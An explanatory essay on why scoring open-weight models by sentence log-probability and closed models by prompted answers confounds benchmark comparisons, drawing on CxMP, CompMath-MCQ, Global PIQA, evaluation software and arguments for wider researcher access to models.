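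Leaving out closed models keeps the scores comparable, because they all come from the same formula. But the excluded models are mostly large and heavily post-trained, so they may not share a weakness found in the remaining models. This is less of a problem for testers who can run Kimi K3.1 Pro than it was for testers in 2024, when open-weight models were weaker.

### Scoring open and closed models differently

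*CxMP* tests whether models understand what grammatical constructions imply. For example, "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" implies that helping Emma is harder. Each item has two versions, one that follows such a sentence with a true statement and one that follows it with a false statement. In this example, the true statement is "Helping Emma is more difficult than helping Lisa", and the false one swaps the names. For open models, Oba and Sugawara compared the log-probabilities per token of the two versions. For GPT-5, they put both versions in a prompt and asked which was more likely.

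GPT-5 interpreted most of the nine constructions correctly, while Llama 3.1 70B still had trouble with some. Oba and Sugawara treat GPT-5 as an approximate upper bound for the open models. To avoid giving it an advantage, they told it in the prompt to choose the text with the higher likelihood and to consider the whole text, and they randomized which version was labeled A. But telling a model to choose the likelier text doesn't make it use its own probabilities, and Song and colleagues found no sign that models do so. GPT-5 could also compare the two versions directly, whereas an open model's score for one version doesn't depend on the other.

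Oba and Sugawara's method of making the items may also have helped GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote the example sentences. A language model, apparently also GPT-5, then judged whether each sentence agreed with the statement meant to follow from it, and only the pairs it approved counted toward the final scores. If GPT-5 did the checking, this step removed items on which it disagreed with the answer key before it took the test. Most of the remaining items seem sound, since a majority of human judges agreed with the key on 96.65% of a sample of 896. The human judgments don't show whether the removed items were bad or merely hard for GPT-5.

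Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, made a similar split with 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions, each with three options. They scored open models by the log-likelihood per token of each option's text after the question. Closed models received the question and all three options, and had to reply with only the number of their choice inside a tag. A reply in any other format counted as wrong. The table shows some of the results:

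| Model | Scoring method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Log-likelihood | 70.4% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Log-likelihood | 82.0% |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | Log-likelihood | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B Instruct | Log-likelihood | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Written choice | 86.5% |
| GPT-5 | Written choice | 90.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Written choice | 90.9% |

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that closed models still lead but that specialized open models are catching up. The best closed model is only 1.5 points ahead of the best open one. With 1,500 questions, the difference between two independent scores near 90% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the lead could be due to chance even if both models had been scored the same way.

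The two methods also give models different tasks. One question asks for the singular values of a matrix A, and the options are the eigenvalues of AᵀA, their absolute values and their square roots. A closed model could compare the three options and rule some out, while an open model was scored on each option without being shown the others. However, only the closed models could lose marks for formatting.

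Raimondi and colleagues give good reasons for preferring log-likelihood. It needs no program to extract answers, doesn't depend on sampling, and is less sensitive to the order of the options. But they could use it only for the open models, so the closed models' scores still depend on answer extraction and sampling, and are more sensitive to option order. This makes comparisons between open and closed models less reliable than comparisons within either group.

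### Separating the model from the method

In an invented example, an evaluation scores an open model at 80% by sentence probability and a closed model at 90% by its answers to a prompt. The open model scores 88% when given the same prompt.

| | Sentence probability | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | 80% | 88% |
| Closed model | Unavailable | 90% |

The original 10-point gap can now be split in two:

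90 − 80 = (90 − 88) + (88 − 80) = 2 + 8

The closed model leads by 2 points when both models answer the same prompt. The other 8 points come from scoring the open model with a different method. An effect of that size is realistic, since White and Arase's post-trained Qwen2.5 72B scored 12 points higher when prompted.

Mixed scoring can also hide a gap. If the open model is small and scores only 55% when prompted, the calculation becomes:

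90 − 80 = (90 − 55) + (55 − 80) = 35 − 25

The closed model is then 35 points better at answering the question, but the mixed comparison shows a lead of only 10.

Testers can remedy this by scoring the open models both by probability and by prompting, reporting the difference, and using only the prompted scores to compare them with closed models. This takes little extra work because they are already running the open models. Both *CxMP* and *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* include post-trained open models that could have answered the closed models' prompts. The prompted comparison should also give every model the same worked examples, option orders and allowance for reasoning.

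The cell for the closed model's probability score stays empty. In this example the score could be 92% or 70%, and the table gives no way to tell which. Subtracting the open model's 8-point difference from the closed model's 90% would not give a reliable estimate, because the difference between the methods varies too much from model to model. Among White and Arase's models, post-trained Gemma 4 31B scored 29 points higher when prompted than by probability, and the base version of Gemma 4 E4B scored 24 points lower.

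### Asking every model

*Global PIQA* (2025) tests everyday knowledge in 141 language varieties. One part has 100 questions in each of 136 varieties, written separately for each, and many concern local food, customs or traditions. The other part has about 100 questions translated into 131 varieties. Each question can be used in two formats. In the cloze format, the tester compares the log-probabilities per byte of the candidate answers. In the generation format, the model writes a reply that must end with "The best answer is:" and a letter.

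The benchmark's guidance is to use the cloze format for base models but the generation format for most purposes. Generation works for nearly every model people use, including those whose APIs return only text. This is a better reason to prefer it than the stated one, that base models can do poorly on the cloze format without worked examples, because many base models do even worse on questions.

A 2026 revision tested 139 open-weight models and seven closed ones, and used generated answers for its main results. Gemma 4 31B scored highest among the open-weight models, with 84.9% on the questions written separately for each language and 82.4% on the translated ones. Some closed models exceeded 90% on both. The charts show the closed models as horizontal lines marking a level to aim for, because the paper avoids comparing them directly with open models. Its text still describes a gap between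 the two groups.

Even when all models are tested in the same format, other differences remain. The closed models reasoned before answering, and the open models had stricter sampling settings. GPT-5.4 models used up their token allowance on about 1% to 3% of replies, mostly in languages with little text online, and had to answer again with less reasoning. Generating answers can also be too expensive for some models to be included. Claude Opus was left out because testing it would have cost an estimated $400, more than all seven closed models that were tested.

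Testing every model on generated answers most disadvantages base models and small models, some of which answer at chance about sentences they usually rank correctly by probability. Developers can still use the cloze version of *Global PIQA* to track a model's progress during training, but its scores aren't directly comparable to those from generated answers.

Even when every model answers under the same instructions, a gap in scores may not come from the models themselves. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, found that the flagship closed models beat the open-weight ones by 20 raw points on one set of tasks and 16 on another. It treats these as differences between systems, because a closed API may add the provider's prompts, decoding settings, processing of the output, and possibly hidden search or other tools. The 20-point gap is useful to a law firm choosing a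 product, but much harder to interpret for a researcher asking whether one network reasons better than another.

### What the testing software accepts

Common testing software reflects the split between open and closed models. According to lm-evaluation-harness's *Custom Model Backend*, a programmer who connects a new kind of model has to write three functions. One returns the log-probability of a continuation given the text before it, another returns the log-probability of a whole text, and the third generates text. Each benchmark task calls the function it needs, but an API that returns only text can support only the third.

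According to *API Model Backend*, its guide to commercial and other APIs, lm-evaluation-harness therefore supports likelihood and multiple-choice tasks, such as MMLU, only through completion interfaces, which accept plain text, and not through chat interfaces.

The restriction applies to the interface, so post-trained models can still be scored through a completion interface. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* describes a method in which the software writes the template's markers into the text and sends the result as an ordinary string. The software also omits the usual space between the question and the answer, since the template handles the spacing. A tester can do this with an open-weight model on their own computer, but not with a commercial model available only through a chat interface.

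NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* requires a completion interface that not only accepts plain text but also supports *logprobs* and *echo*, the settings OpenAI once offered for scoring supplied text. The tester also needs the model's tokenizer so that the software can find where the question ends and the candidate answer begins. NVIDIA lists ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande among the affected tasks.

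Running the standard version of one of these likelihood tasks on both Llama and Claude gives a score only for Llama. The quickest way to get a score for Claude is to write a separate prompt for it, but then the two models are scored by different methods. Raimondi and colleagues did much the same, using lm-evaluation-harness for the open models and their own prompt for the closed ones. Evaluation software could make this confound easier to avoid by offering a generated-answer version of every likelihood task and running it on the open models too, as the two formats of *Global PIQA* already allow.

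### The case for wider access

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that closed models in their current form are unsuitable for most research that evaluates or compares language models, partly because nobody can repeat the measurements. It cites a test of whether models can recognize prime numbers, on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between versions released three months apart in 2023. Both of those GPT-3.5 versions have since been withdrawn, so nobody can investigate the change further.

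A provider that returns token probabilities can still withdraw a model, as OpenAI did with the two davinci models. Michaelov and colleagues want providers to let researchers select an exact version, to keep that version available for a reasonable period, and to assure researchers that it hasn't changed.

They also argue that generated text alone can't answer some questions. In one of their examples, Marissa has forgotten her pillow on a camping trip, so she fills an old sweater with something. *Leaves* would work, but *water* wouldn't. Comparing the probabilities of the two words shows whether the model assigns a higher probability to the possible event, even if the word it would write is *clothes*. Asking the model which word makes sense is a different task, which they think favours larger and more heavily post-trained models and so could exaggerate how much better closed models are than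 open ones.

Experiments on small and base models support that worry. But even if a prompted score overstates how well a model's distribution separates good sentences from bad ones, it can still accurately measure how well the model answers questions, which is what most users care about.

Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for some purposes. A single success can prove that a task is possible, and research on how chatbots affect people should study the chatbots people use. For most other research, they advise using open-weight models and say reviewers should be able to reject papers that don't justify their conclusions about closed ones. They respond to the objection that large open models are expensive to run by saying that some hosting services return log-probabilities, and that public projects such as the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States give researchers free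 access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

Stephen Casper and colleagues made a related argument for access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), arguing that safety auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss problems. With access to the weights and internal activations, auditors can attack the model more effectively, study how it works and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. Evaluators who need only the log-probabilities of supplied sentences are asking for much less. A provider could give approved evaluators these log-probabilities while keeping them out of its public API, which would limit the risk of distillation.

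Some evaluators now have much more access than the public. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It is unclear from that phrase alone whether METR can get the log-probability of a sentence it chooses.

Such a measurement would also be hard to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. Under the same terms, Anthropic could also withhold sentence log-probabilities, which are non-public because its public API doesn't return them.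 METR might still be able to report how a model did on a set of minimal pairs, but other researchers would lack the scores needed to check the result.
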